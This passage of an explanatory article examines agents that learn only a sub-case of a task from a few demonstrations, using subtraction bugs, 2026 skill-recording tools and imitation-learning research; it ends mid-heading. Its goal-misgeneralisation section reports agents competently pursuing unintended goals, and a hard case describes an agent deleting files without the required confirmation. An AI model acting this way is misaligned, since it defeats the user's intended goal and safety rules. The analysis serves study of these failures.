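# Edge-case overfitting in agents trained on a few demonstrations, and how to detect it during training

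## Teaching an agent by showing it examples

In learning from demonstration, a person teaches a computer a task by doing it. The person does not have to write a program or be able to explain the procedure. A system records what the person does, and a learning method uses the recording to produce a program that can handle new cases. Researchers call this imitation learning when the learner is a robot or a neural network, and programming by demonstration when it is office software. The learner is an *agent*, a program that repeatedly observes a situation, chooses an action and observes the result.

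People usually want to give only a few examples because each one takes time. But an agent trained on so few can learn a rule that is right for every example it saw and wrong for other inputs of the same task. We call this failure *edge-case overfitting*, and we illustrate it with written subtraction because everyone has learned it.

### What a demonstration contains

A *demonstration* is a recording of a person or program carrying out a task, stored as a sequence of situations and the action taken in each. Suppose a user works out 685 − 243 on a screen, column by column from the right. The first situation is the page with the two numbers and no answer, and the action is to write 2 under the units. The second situation is the same page with the 2 added, and the action is to write 4 under the tens. The third action is to write 4 under the hundreds, which completes the answer, 442. Each situation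 and its action form one *step*, so this demonstration has three steps.

A recording of office work has the same form, with screenshots as the situations and clicks and keystrokes as the actions. Neither kind of recording includes the person's reasons. The subtraction record shows that the user wrote 2 below a 5 and a 3, but not whether the user subtracted the bottom digit from the top one or the smaller digit from the larger.

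### From a recording to a policy

The agent learns a *policy*, a rule that maps what it observes to its next action. The demonstrator hopes the policy will match the *intended rule*, which is the procedure they mean to teach and is correct on every input of the task.

The most direct method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to copy the actions. Write $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for the probability that a policy with adjustable numbers $\theta$ gives to action $a$ in situation $s$. Training changes $\theta$ so as to lower the loss

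$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

where the sum runs over the $N$ demonstrated steps, 60 in the subtraction case. The loss reaches zero when the policy gives probability 1 to each action the user took. Nothing in the formula mentions subtraction, or any step outside the recordings. Training consists of many small adjustments, and engineers usually save copies of the model along the way. Each saved copy is a *checkpoint*.

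Fine-tuning a language model on worked solutions is the same computation applied to text. The situation is the problem plus the solution so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A behaviour-cloned network may start with random weights, but a language model has already been trained on a lot of arithmetic, so 20 examples adjust an existing ability instead of building one from nothing.

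A second approach is to put the demonstrations in the model's context, the text it reads before it answers, without changing its weights. For example, the context might contain twenty worked subtractions followed by a new problem, which the model then works in the same way. The effect lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context.

Another approach is to turn the recording into a written procedure. In the older form, which Hirzel (2022) describes in a survey of ways to program with little or no code, the user performs the task with mouse and keyboard, and the system records a program that can repeat it. Exact replay is of limited use (Hirzel's example is a program that can order a taxi to only one address), so the system has to work out which parts of the recording should vary, and a single demonstration leaves that ambiguous. In the newer form, called skill induction, a language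 model uses the recording to write a *skill*, a file of instructions in ordinary language that an agent reads the next time it does the task. The policy then consists of the model and the skill.

A written skill has an advantage over a trained network because the user can read it. A user who read "take the smaller digit from the larger" would probably object. An omission is harder to catch. For example, "Subtract each column, starting from the right" looks fine but leaves out what to do when the top digit is too small.

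To check any of these policies, the user runs it on problems. A *rollout* is one complete attempt in which the agent's own actions determine what it sees next. In subtraction, for example, the agent writes a units digit, right or wrong, and continues to the end with that digit on the page. A check that takes less work gives the agent the correct history before each step and asks only for the next action. The share of actions it gets right is its step-level accuracy. Both checks need a *held-out set* of problems that were not used in training, such as five more subtractions that the user works and keeps for testing.

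### Recording features released in 2026

Until recently, teaching software by demonstration required a research prototype or a specialised automation product. In the summer of 2026, two of the largest AI companies added this feature to their ordinary applications, and both chose to turn demonstrations into written skills.

OpenAI released its version, for its agent Codex, in June. According to the feature's documentation page, OpenAI's *Record & Replay*, Codex observes the user's actions and the window content while the user performs a workflow on a Mac, such as filing an expense or downloading a recurring report. Codex then drafts a skill that explains when to use the workflow, what inputs it needs, which steps to follow and how to verify the result. The next time, the user supplies whatever has changed, such as a new date range. The announcement, OpenAI's *Introducing Record & Replay*,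 says that showing the workflow once produces an "inspectable, editable skill".

Anthropic followed on July 21 with a feature for Cowork, the part of the Claude desktop app that carries out tasks for the user. Sood (2026), in *Forget prompts*, reported the rollout to Pro, Max and Team subscribers and found the feature already live in her account. According to Anthropic's *How to create custom skills*, the user sends Claude a screen recording of up to about ten minutes, with clicks, typing and voice. Claude then proposes a new skill, or a change to an existing one if the recording overlaps with it, and the user reads the proposal and saves or dismisses it. Anthropic does not retain the video and audio, but a set of screenshots stays with the task.

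Anthropic and OpenAI both ask users to supply the reasons that a recording alone lacks. Anthropic recommends talking while recording to explain what the screen can't show, "like why you skip a step or how you choose between two options". OpenAI asks users to state beforehand which inputs might vary, and to edit the skill afterwards to cover hidden preferences and decision points. However, a user who doesn't encounter a decision point while recording has no occasion to explain it, and may not think of it later.

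A flawed skill can also spread to other agents. *Record and Replay* (2026), a personal blog's account of the OpenAI feature, lists more than a dozen tools that read the same skill format without modification, including Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot. One employee's recording can end up guiding every agent a team uses.

### How much a recorded skill helps

The companies' pages give no success rates, so any numbers have to come from research. The most relevant paper is *Work2Skill* (October 2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and three other institutions. The team recorded one demonstration for each of 350 desktop tasks from two existing benchmarks: 64 office and everyday tasks from MyPCBench and 286 general computer tasks from OSWorld-Verified. A typical recording lasts one to two minutes and contains a little over 30 actions. The team kept only complete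 recordings that ended in success.

The recorder aligns the screen video with mouse and keyboard events and, where an application provides it, with the accessibility tree, the list of named controls that screen readers use. With the tree, a click at certain coordinates becomes a click on a named button. A language model writes the skill from this material, looking up frames and video intervals when something is unclear. It is instructed to replace details specific to the recording with general descriptions and to keep selection rules, dependencies between steps and completion checks. The model does not test the skill. The automatic checks at the end cover the file's structure and the use of the required tools, so a skill can pass them and still be wrong.

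The team then gave the skills to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both from spring 2026, and to two smaller open models from the Qwen3.5 family. Each model's average score was higher with a skill than without one, by 4.67 to 10.54 points out of 100 on the MyPCBench tasks and by 3.11 to 7.50 points on the OSWorld-Verified tasks.

Those gains were measured on the same tasks the humans had demonstrated. The team also wrote a variant of each MyPCBench task, with different entities, parameters or constraints in the same application, and reused the old skills on it. In one variant, the task was to book a flight to another destination, on another date, with a different seat preference. The results on both sets are below, converted from percentages into tasks fully solved out of 64.

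| Model | Demonstrated tasks, no skill | Demonstrated tasks, with skill | Changed tasks, no skill | Changed tasks, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 31 | 24 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27 | 32 | 29 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 6 | 13 | 8 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |

So a skill written from one recording carries over to new values, at least within the same application. This is decent evidence that an agent can do more than repeat what it saw. The margins are small, four to six tasks per model on the changed set, but they are all in the same direction.

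The table doesn't show what happens when a new input needs a step that the recording lacks, because *Work2Skill* averages over all 64 variants, whether or not they need new steps. A different travel date leaves the steps unchanged, like different numbers in an easy subtraction, but a different constraint might require a decision the demonstrator never had to make.

One comparison in the paper shows that an agent's performance can depend heavily on how guidance is extracted from a recording. The team applied its own method and two earlier ones, ShowUI-Aloha and Demo2Tutorial, to a single demonstration of a restaurant booking with three fallback restaurants. GPT-5.5 met all eight requirements with guidance from the new method. With guidance from either older method, it made the main booking but left the fallbacks incomplete and scored 55 out of 100. Guidance can also make results worse than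 having none. Claude Opus 4.8 fully solved 27 of the demonstrated MyPCBench tasks unaided and 22 with the text from ShowUI-Aloha.

### Twenty subtractions and two rules

In arithmetic, we can say exactly what the right rule is. A user demonstrates 20 three-digit subtractions, none of which needs borrowing. Borrowing means taking 1 from the next column to the left and adding 10 to the current column when the top digit is smaller than the bottom one. The user intends the agent to learn the ordinary school procedure, including borrowing. But subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column fits all 60 single-column steps equally well.

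Both rules give 442 for 685 − 243. For 523 − 187, the school procedure gives 336, while the second rule, which subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, gives 464. The rules disagree on every problem that needs borrowing, because they always give different digits in the column just left of the first one that borrows. Of the 405,450 pairs of three-digit numbers whose difference is zero or more, only 136,125 need no borrowing, so the second rule gets about two thirds of the task wrong even though it fits every demonstration.

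If a user drew 20 of these pairs at random, the chance that none required borrowing would be less than one in a billion. But most teachers would start with the easy pairs, and a user who does the same gets a set without borrowing on the first try.

A *problem type* is a class of inputs that need the same steps or decisions. In subtraction, problems without borrowing are one type, and problems that need a borrow only in the units column are another. A third type needs borrowing across a zero, as in 403 − 128, where the tens digit is 0 and the borrow has to come from the hundreds.

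The second rule, subtracting the smaller digit from the larger whichever is on top, is a well-known mistake among schoolchildren. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton made the study of such mistakes famous with a 1978 article in *Cognitive Science*. In an earlier technical report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977) had already listed this one as a common "bug". They broke subtraction into small subprocedures and added faulty versions of them, so that a computer could run a faulty procedure and compare its answers with a child's. For 15300 − 9522, this bug gives 14222 instead of 5778.

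Brown and colleagues found more broadly that children are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. One boy's teacher had thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. They worked out that whenever a column produced a carry, he wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. He did much the same in multiplication.

In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) accepted a bug only if it reproduced a pupil's answers on an entire test. Their catalogue includes smaller-from-larger, with the example 81 − 38 = 57, and its opposite, borrowing in every column whether or not the column needs it. They quote Young and O'Shea's suggestion that a child might pick up the habit of always borrowing from a series of examples that all required it.

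On that suggestion, the fault lies in the choice of examples. VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argued more generally that pupils learn arithmetic mainly by generalising from worked examples, and much less from the teacher's explanations. By an example he meant an execution of the procedure, which is nearly the same as a demonstration in the sense used here. He meant his claim to describe learning over a whole curriculum, and conceded that it does poorly as a second-by-second description of a classroom.

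VanLehn noted that some bugs appear because the test includes problems that the pupils have not yet learned to do. Brown and VanLehn explain smaller-from-larger this way. A child whose procedure lacks the borrowing step reaches a column like 3 − 7, gets stuck, and swaps the digits to continue. On this account, the child may not have held the wrong rule while doing the easy problems and may have formed it only at the first hard column. Other pupils in the same position stop working on the problem, leave the column blank, or write a zero.

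The 20 demonstrations are consistent with every one of those responses, because they contain no column in which the top digit is the smaller one. A behaviour-cloned policy could write 4, 0 or nothing under 3 − 7, and its training loss would be the same. The children's responses don't predict which mistake a trained agent would make.

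## What it means to learn only a sub-case of a task

A student who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column gets a problem wrong exactly when it requires borrowing. This sharp boundary makes the error a good model for an exact definition, though few real failures have one.

### The definition

Let $X$ be the domain of the task, meaning all the inputs the user wants the agent to handle. Let $f$ be the intended rule and $g$ the learned policy, so that $f(x)$ is the correct result on input $x$ and $g(x)$ is the result the agent reaches when it works on $x$ by itself. The two rules agree on the set

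$$S = \{x \in X : g(x) = f(x)\}.$$

Let $D$ be the inputs the user demonstrated. Training has ended in edge-case overfitting if

1. all or most of $D$ lies inside $S$,
2. $g$ is also right on inputs in $S$ that nobody demonstrated, and
3. the inputs outside $S$ include all or nearly all of at least one problem type.

In the subtraction example, $S$ contains the pairs that need no borrowing. These pairs make up about a third of $X$ and include all 20 demonstrations. If a task allows several good results, $f(x)$ is the set of acceptable results, and $S$ contains the inputs for which $g(x)$ is in that set.

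Condition 1 allows "most" because a few examples of the missing type may not change the policy. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), the winning entry in a robotics competition, describes a block-stacking task with one stage where the robot must hold both blocks in the air at once. Only one of the organisers' 141 demonstrations shows this. A policy could match the other 140 and never complete that stage.

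The phrase "edge-case overfitting" has no standard definition, and both halves of it can mislead. An overfit model, in the usual sense given in Google's machine-learning material for developers, predicts its training data very well and new data poorly. But a learner that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger would still get new subtraction problems right if they didn't require borrowing. The sub-case an agent learns can be common or rare, although "edge case" suggests a rare one. For example, if a user records only domestic expense claims, which are the common case, the agent may mishandle foreign ones. If the user happens to record a rare claim that needed a second approval, the agent may seek a second approval for every claim.

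Program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs from examples or specifications, has a close formal precedent. *Overfitting in Synthesis* (Padhi, Millstein and colleagues, 2019) measures the potential for overfitting by counting the candidate expressions that fit the given examples but violate the specification. *SynGuar* (2021) gives the example of a user who wants a program that extracts the first four words of a text. From two examples, the tool produced a program that was wrong about all four words, and it was still overfitting with nine examples. *Automatic Programming* (2024) describes the same problem in synthesised code generally and also calls it overfitting.

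*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (2018), a paper on automatic bug fixing, distinguishes partial patches, which repair only some of the inputs that used to fail, from patches that break inputs that used to work. Similarly, a language model fine-tuned on 20 easy subtractions might fail at borrowing because it never could borrow or because it lost the ability during fine-tuning. The definition covers both cases because it depends only on the final policy. Testing the original model on a few borrowing problems would show which one happened.

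### Memorised examples and noise

A policy that had memorised the 20 worked problems and their answers would also fit every demonstration. It would fail on 574 − 231, a new problem without borrowing, while the smaller-from-larger rule gives the correct answer, 343. The definition includes condition 2 because a new problem of a demonstrated type normally distinguishes memorisation from a sub-case rule.

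The check works only if there are fresh problems to test on. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers the task of recognising strings that consist of some 0s followed by the same number of 1s. Suppose the training set contains every string of up to four characters. Only 01 and 0011 qualify, so a rule that lists those two strings fits all the data but wrongly rejects every longer string of this form. No short strings remain for a test, and a memorised list is the same function here as a general rule for short strings.

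A real policy can learn partly the demonstrated sub-case and partly the wider task. In *Correcting Persistent Failures in Point-Cloud Grasping Policies using Human Demonstrations* (2026), people demonstrated grasps that a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a reward) kept getting wrong. Adding the demonstrations raised success from 21.2% to 45.2% on the demonstrated cases, but only from 26.1% to 33.6% on similar held-out cases, and part of that smaller gain may come from how the researchers selected the cases. Most of the benefit seems to have been limited to the situations people demonstrated.

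Fitting noise is a different problem, which AWS, Amazon's cloud division, lists separately from memorisation among the causes of overfitting. Suppose the user mistypes 5 as the answer to 8 − 4, and the agent repeats the error in similar columns. If the user records the same 20 problems again and retrains the agent, this error will probably disappear. The agent will still learn smaller-from-larger from the second recording, because that rule fits 60 correct steps and doesn't depend on a typing error.

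### Features that should not matter

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) describe cloned policies that mistake the causes of the expert's actions. In their example, a driver brakes for a pedestrian, and braking turns on a dashboard light. A network that sees the dashboard can learn to brake when the light is on. This fits the recordings but fails on the road, where the light stays off until the agent brakes. They reproduced the effect in Atari games by showing the previous action as a number on the screen. In Pong, the policy that saw this number predicted unseen expert actions better than the policy without it, but played worse.

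The brake-light policy also agrees with the intended rule on some set $S$, so by the definition alone it could count as edge-case overfitting. It differs from smaller-from-larger in the feature that separates $S$ from the rest of $X$. In smaller-from-larger, that feature is whether a top digit is smaller than the one below it, which the intended rule also depends on, while in the brake-light policy it is the light, which the intended rule ignores. An experimenter can tell the two apart by changing only the irrelevant feature. If the agent's action changes when someone switches the light on in an otherwise identical scene, the agent is relying on the light.

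Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write this requirement as $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$, where $a$ is the action, $u$ is what should determine it (such as an object's shape and position), and $v$ is incidental (such as the background texture).

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, tested whether robot policies follow text instructions, written in the style of spoken language, or the camera viewpoint. During training, each of two tasks had its own viewpoint. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the camera instead of the instruction. Results varied widely among policies trained on the same data: SmolVLA, a small model, never followed the camera, while some larger models often did. The demonstrations alone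 therefore do not determine which rule an agent learns.

The most common irrelevant feature may be the agent's own last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a car waiting at a red light that turns green. The expert brakes at every step until the light changes, and accelerates at every step after that. Repeating the previous action is correct at every step except the one where the expert starts to accelerate, but a car that follows this rule never moves.

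To detect copying, they trained a small network to predict each action from the previous nine. In all six simulated robot tasks, the cloned policy's actions were more predictable than the expert's. For a hopping robot, the mean squared prediction error was 0.0086 on the expert's actions and 0.0011 on the clone's. There is no reason to expect this pattern from a sub-case rule like smaller-from-larger, because its output depends on the digits in each new column.

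Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argued that feedback, rather than causality, explains the results of these experiments. The agent's actions change what it sees next, so it meets situations that are rare in the recordings. They rejected the causal explanation because the learner could observe everything that influenced the expert, so plain cloning would recover the expert's policy if it had unlimited data covering every situation.

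Recent work on robots with memory supports the emphasis on coverage. Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, found that policies trained to predict 50 actions at a time avoided the worst of the copycat problem, though a large gap remained. They then trained the policy on a password-entry task to track how many buttons it had pressed, which is what the task requires. Its count became more accurate on unseen expert recordings, but its success rate fell from 55.5% to 19.0%. They concluded that the recordings contained too few of the histories a robot produces when it makes and corrects mistakes.

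More data does not always fix this, though. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, studied a module that learns to correct a robot's main policy from human takeovers. The module's target is the human's action minus the main policy's action. If the module also receives the main policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action. They proved that learning the correction is then equivalent to learning the human's whole action from scratch, however many takeovers the module sees. To avoid this, they removed that input. They also reviewed earlier remedies for causal confusion and found that nobody had shown any of them to transfer from one instance of the problem to another.

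### Accumulated errors and missing capacity

An agent can also fail because small mistakes lead it into situations the demonstrator never visited, where it makes more mistakes. In a long subtraction, for example, one misplaced digit might lead to further errors. Restoring the correct history just before the failed step tests whether earlier mistakes caused the failure. On 523 − 187, an agent that always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger still writes 4 in the ones column, even when its earlier work is correct.

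A policy that has learned only a sub-case can easily appear to have learned the whole task. In *Practice Is Not Free*, Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) trained a robot arm to put a cube in a tray. The policy succeeded the first time they ran it alone, then failed five times out of five when they ran it in a continuous loop. It had learned the task only from the arm's home position, where every demonstration had started, but in the loop each attempt started wherever the last one had ended. Moving the arm home between attempts removed the failure, which could otherwise be mistaken for accumulated error.

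Sometimes the model cannot represent the intended rule. A policy that receives only one column at a time cannot determine whether the column to the right has borrowed, so no demonstrations will teach it to subtract. Training the same model on demonstrations that cover every problem type is a way to check for this. If it succeeds, it can represent the rule, and the original demonstrations were too narrow. If it fails, the cause is less clear, because the training method could also be responsible.

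Yang and colleagues provide evidence that a model can learn a narrow rule even when it could learn a better one. They trained small language models to evaluate expressions step by step, and added a cue to the steps that always matched the answer. In six versions of the experiment, accuracy was at least 99.7% when the cue matched the answer and between 0.3% and 14.7% when it didn't. Most of the wrong answers followed the cue. When Yang and colleagues left out the cue and provided enough training data, the same kind of network evaluated unseen expressions almost perfectly, which suggests that it had the capacity to learn the better rule. The high scores with the cue don't prove this, since copying the cue would also produce them.

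### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often skipped it. This is an example of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for an unintended goal. Placing the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Institutional AI* (2026) still cites the experiments of 2021 and 2022 as the most direct evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously in AI systems.

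Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning in *Goal Misgeneralization*, and one of their cases closely resembles edge-case overfitting. They gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten example dialogues in which a computer evaluates expressions such as $j + o - 6$. Every expression had exactly two unknowns, and the computer asked for both values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?" before answering, because it had learned a rule that requires at least one question.

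This failure fits the descriptions of both edge-case overfitting and goal misgeneralisation. Expressions without unknowns are a problem type outside $S$, and the model competently pursued a recognisable goal on them. Shah and colleagues count a failure as goal misgeneralisation only if the model is capable of the intended task in the new setting, and they provisionally count it as capable if a little tuning or a better prompt is enough to make it do the task. Edge-case overfitting has no such requirement. A network trained from scratch on easy subtractions may be unable to borrow, while a fine-tuned language model may be able to borrow but not do it. Both could write 464 for 523 − 187, but only the language model would be a candidate for goal misgeneralisation.

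*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) suggests a way to help distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. Making an agent better at planning should reduce failures of skill, but it can worsen failures caused by a wrong goal, because the agent pursues that goal more effectively. For example, a CoinRun agent with the wrong goal reaches the wrong place sooner if it jumps better. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) points out that the two are often hard to tell apart in practice, partly because pursuing the wrong goal may make an agent look incapable.

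### Whose task is it?

The definition's main weakness is that it depends on $f$ and $X$, which both come from the user. For any policy $g$, a user could want exactly $g$, and for that user $S$ is the whole of $X$. The agent and its training data are therefore not enough to show that the agent learned only a sub-case.

In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. The agent failed if it was supposed to collect lines, as they note, but did well if it was supposed to collect yellow things.

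Telrandhe and Sharma first trained a robot arm on 51 demonstrations spread over a wide area, and it succeeded in 8 of 20 trials. A policy trained on 43 demonstrations inside a small taped square succeeded in 10 of 10 trials there. The narrower policy is better for someone who always puts the cube in the square, but it covers only a small part of the table for someone who wants the whole table cleared.

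Intentions are less private than this suggests, because a user who can't state the rule can usually still say whether a given input belongs to the task. A teacher shown 523 − 187 would say that a pupil who has learned subtraction should be able to do it, even if the teacher never thought about borrowing while choosing the examples. $X$ is then the set of inputs the user would accept as part of the task, whether or not they had them in mind. In the Gopher experiment, the prompt stated the intention explicitly by telling the model to give the value once it knew all the variables.

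This settles most cases, but not all. Someone who recorded yellow lines may have no view about yellow gems, in which case there is no fact about whether the agent got it wrong. It seems best to leave such inputs out of $X$ until the user decides. Users can also change their minds after they see what the agent does, so it is safer to ask them beforehand. It is also easier for them to say whether an input belongs in $X$ than whether a result is correct. A hurried user might wrongly accept 464 as the answer to 523 − 187. Arithmetic has an independent standard, but in many office tasks the user's considered judgement is the only one available.

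### Three hard cases

Suppose an agent solves every subtraction that doesn't require borrowing, but stops and asks for help at the first column that does. Strictly speaking, it has learned only a sub-case, because asking for help doesn't solve the problem. Most users would still much prefer it to an agent that writes a wrong answer. The simplest solution is to let the user decide whether asking counts as an acceptable result, and to report solved, declined and wrong problems separately either way.

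Declining also works only if the agent can tell when it is outside $S$. Telrandhe and Sharma wrote a rule by hand that made their robot call for a person whenever the cube lay outside both the square and the tray. The rule checked the cube's position but not the arm's, so it did not prevent the five failures in the loop.

An agent can be right on 99% of the inputs it meets in practice and wrong on a rare, dangerous type, such as a payment to an account that has just changed hands. If the demonstrations left that type out, this is edge-case overfitting, because condition 3 concerns whole types of input, however rare. If the type makes up 1% of inputs, 20 demonstrations chosen at random will omit it 82% of the time, and a random test of 100 problems will omit it 37% of the time. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) made the same objection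 to judging agents by average reward. They wrote tests for specific situations in the cooking game Overcooked and learned more about an agent's robustness from these than from its average reward. How much the failure matters depends separately on how much harm each mistake does.

The last case is a safety rule that an agent follows only in the kind of task where it was demonstrated. Suppose a user demonstrates 20 email tasks and always asks for confirmation before deleting anything. The agent later asks before it deletes emails, but deletes files without asking. If $X$ contains only email tasks, the agent has learned everything it should, but the user would surely say that the rule applies to files as well. The demonstrations show both how to handle email and a rule that applies to every task. The agent can learn all of the first and only a sub-case of the second, and tests that use only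 email tasks will not reveal the gap.

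## Why a few demonstrations fit more than one rule, and when they are enough

The argument that a small set of demonstrations invites edge-case overfitting has three premises:

1. Several rules fit the demonstrations, and some of them fail on other inputs of the task.
2. Training returns one of these rules, and the learner's built-in preferences determine which.
3. Nothing in the training makes those preferences match the user's intention.

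An agent can therefore learn a rule that covers only a sub-case, even when training goes perfectly. A few examples may still be enough if the learner tends to learn the intended rule, whether by chance or by design. Most of the evidence on both sides is therefore about which rules learners tend to learn and why.

### The rules that remain

Let $H$ be the set of rules a learner can represent, and let $(s_i, a_i)$ be the $N$ demonstrated steps. The rules that fit all of them form the set

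$$V = \{h \in H : h(s_i) = a_i \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, N\}.$$

In the late 1970s, the computer scientist Tom Mitchell called the set of rules that fit all the examples a *version space*. Tessa Lau and colleagues later applied the idea to programming by demonstration, in a text editor that learned repetitive edits from a user's example.

A demonstration removes a rule from $V$ only if that rule would have acted differently from the demonstrator. The table shows the answers that four subtraction rules give on three problems.

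| Rule | 685 − 243 | 523 − 187 | 403 − 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School procedure | 442 | 336 | 275 |
| Smaller digit from larger | 442 | 464 | 325 |
| Write 0 where the top digit is smaller | 442 | 400 | 300 |
| Borrow, but turn a 0 into a 9 without taking 1 from the next column | 442 | 336 | 375 |

If a user demonstrates these three problems correctly, only the school procedure fits the demonstrations, whereas all four rules fit the 20 problems without borrowing. The number of demonstrations matters much less than which rules they exclude. A user who knew the rival rules could choose examples that exclude them, or a system could ask the user about a problem on which the remaining rules give different answers.

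These four rules are a tiny sample. Of the 100 possible pairs of top and bottom digits, 45 have the smaller digit on top. A rule that uses only the current column could give any of ten digits for each of those pairs, so at least $10^{45}$ rules agree with the school procedure on every problem without borrowing.

A complete specification would avoid the ambiguity. For sorting, it would require the output to contain the same items as the input, in sorted order, which excludes every incorrect program. But Arnania, Kobaladze and Sanikidze (2025) note in *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation*, a review of program synthesis, that writing such a specification is often as hard as writing the program. Examples are easier to provide because they leave out most of the specification.

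### How a learner chooses among them

Some learners use an explicit criterion to choose among the rules that fit the demonstrations. A program synthesiser, for instance, might return the shortest program that fits. In a neural network, the criterion is implicit in the architecture, the starting weights and the way training adjusts them, and nobody can work it out in advance.

In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues popularised the term *underspecification* for the resulting problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but behave differently on other kinds of data. Even the random seed, which sets details such as the starting weights, can determine which of these models the procedure returns.

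In *Few-Shot Bayesian Imitation Learning with Logical Program Policies*, Silver, Allen and colleagues (2019) show that two learners can learn different rules from the same demonstrations. They trained a convolutional network, a standard design for images, on up to ten demonstrations of games played on a grid. The network won every game it had trained on but failed to generalise to new layouts. A learner biased toward different rules did far better on those layouts.

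A learner that prefers simple rules can still learn the wrong one, because a rule that covers only a sub-case omits a branch and is often simpler than the intended rule. Subtracting the smaller digit from the larger takes one comparison and no memory of the previous column, so a learner that strongly prefers short rules would learn it instead of the school procedure. Intended rules are usually simple too, so learners' usual preference for simplicity is a good reason to expect some generalisation, and it probably explains why networks don't learn one of the $10^{45}$ arbitrary rules.

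A pretrained language model may instead be more likely to learn the school procedure than the mistake, because the procedure could require less change to what the model already does. So whether 20 examples are enough depends on the learner as well as the examples.

### A model with one true signal and one shortcut

Li (2026), in *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model*, works out exactly when one simple learner prefers a shortcut. The learner predicts a label $Y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, from two inputs that are also $+1$ or $-1$. The input $Z$ is the true signal, which agrees with $Y$ equally often everywhere. The input $S$ is the shortcut, and how often it agrees with $Y$ depends on the *family*, the group of data from which an example comes:

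$$P(Z = Y) = \frac{1+\gamma}{2}, \qquad P(S = Y) = \frac{1+\rho}{2}.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\rho$ are correlations with the label $Y$. A value of 1 means the input always agrees with $Y$, and 0 means it agrees no more often than chance. The average of $\rho$ over the training families is $\bar\rho$.

A rule that copies $Z$ is wrong on a fraction $(1-\gamma)/2$ of the training examples, and the shortcut, which copies $S$, is wrong on a fraction $(1-\bar\rho)/2$. The shortcut therefore makes fewer training errors exactly when $\bar\rho > \gamma$.

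Li proves that logistic regression with a penalty on large weights switches rules at the same point. It predicts the sign of $w_Z Z + w_S S$, so when the two inputs disagree, it follows the one with the larger weight, which is the shortcut when $\bar\rho > \gamma$.

The switch does not by itself cause failure. On a test family with shortcut correlation $\rho_{\text{test}}$, the shortcut rule's error exceeds the true signal's by

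$$\frac{\gamma - \rho_{\text{test}}}{2},$$

which is positive only if $\rho_{\text{test}} < \gamma$. In Li's numerical example, $\gamma = 0.55$ and $\bar\rho = 0.80$, so during training the true signal is right 77.5% of the time and the shortcut 90%. On a test family with $\rho_{\text{test}} = 0.70$, the shortcut rule is wrong 15% of the time and the true signal 22.5%, so the user is better off with the shortcut. On a family with $\rho_{\text{test}} = -0.30$, the same rule is wrong 65% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

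Li also considers a simpler learner, which picks whichever of the two rules makes fewer errors on $n$ training examples. With $\Delta = \bar\rho - \gamma > 0$, it picks the shortcut with probability at least

$$1 - \exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{8}\right).$$

For $\Delta = 0.25$, this is about 0.14 at $n = 20$ and 0.99 at $n = 600$.

The 0.14 is a guaranteed minimum, not an estimate, and it is low because this inequality can't guarantee much from 20 examples. An exact calculation for the same values of $\gamma$ and $\bar\rho$ shows that the shortcut makes strictly fewer errors than the true signal in about 81% of samples of 20. The two rules tie in about 10% of samples, and the true signal wins in only 9%. The bound also applies to a choice between two fixed rules, so it gives no probability for a neural network, which can form many others. But for a network too, more data from the same families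 makes the wrong choice more certain.

Correct demonstrations differ from this example only in that the intended rule matches every step, so $\gamma = 1$. Li shows that in this case, if the shortcut is sometimes wrong in training but better than chance, logistic regression gives it some weight but always gives more to the true signal. The classifier then makes no errors on any family.

In 20 easy subtractions, however, smaller-from-larger always gives the right answer. This corresponds to $\bar\rho = 1$, which Li's theorem excludes. Solving the same equations at that value gives $w_Z = w_S$, so the score is zero whenever the two rules disagree, and the data favor neither rule.

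In the model, even a small share of examples that need borrowing would be enough to favour the intended rule. A real network might need a larger share, because it doesn't receive each rule's answer as a ready-made input, and one rule may be much easier for it to compute than the other.

### How narrow recording sessions create shortcuts

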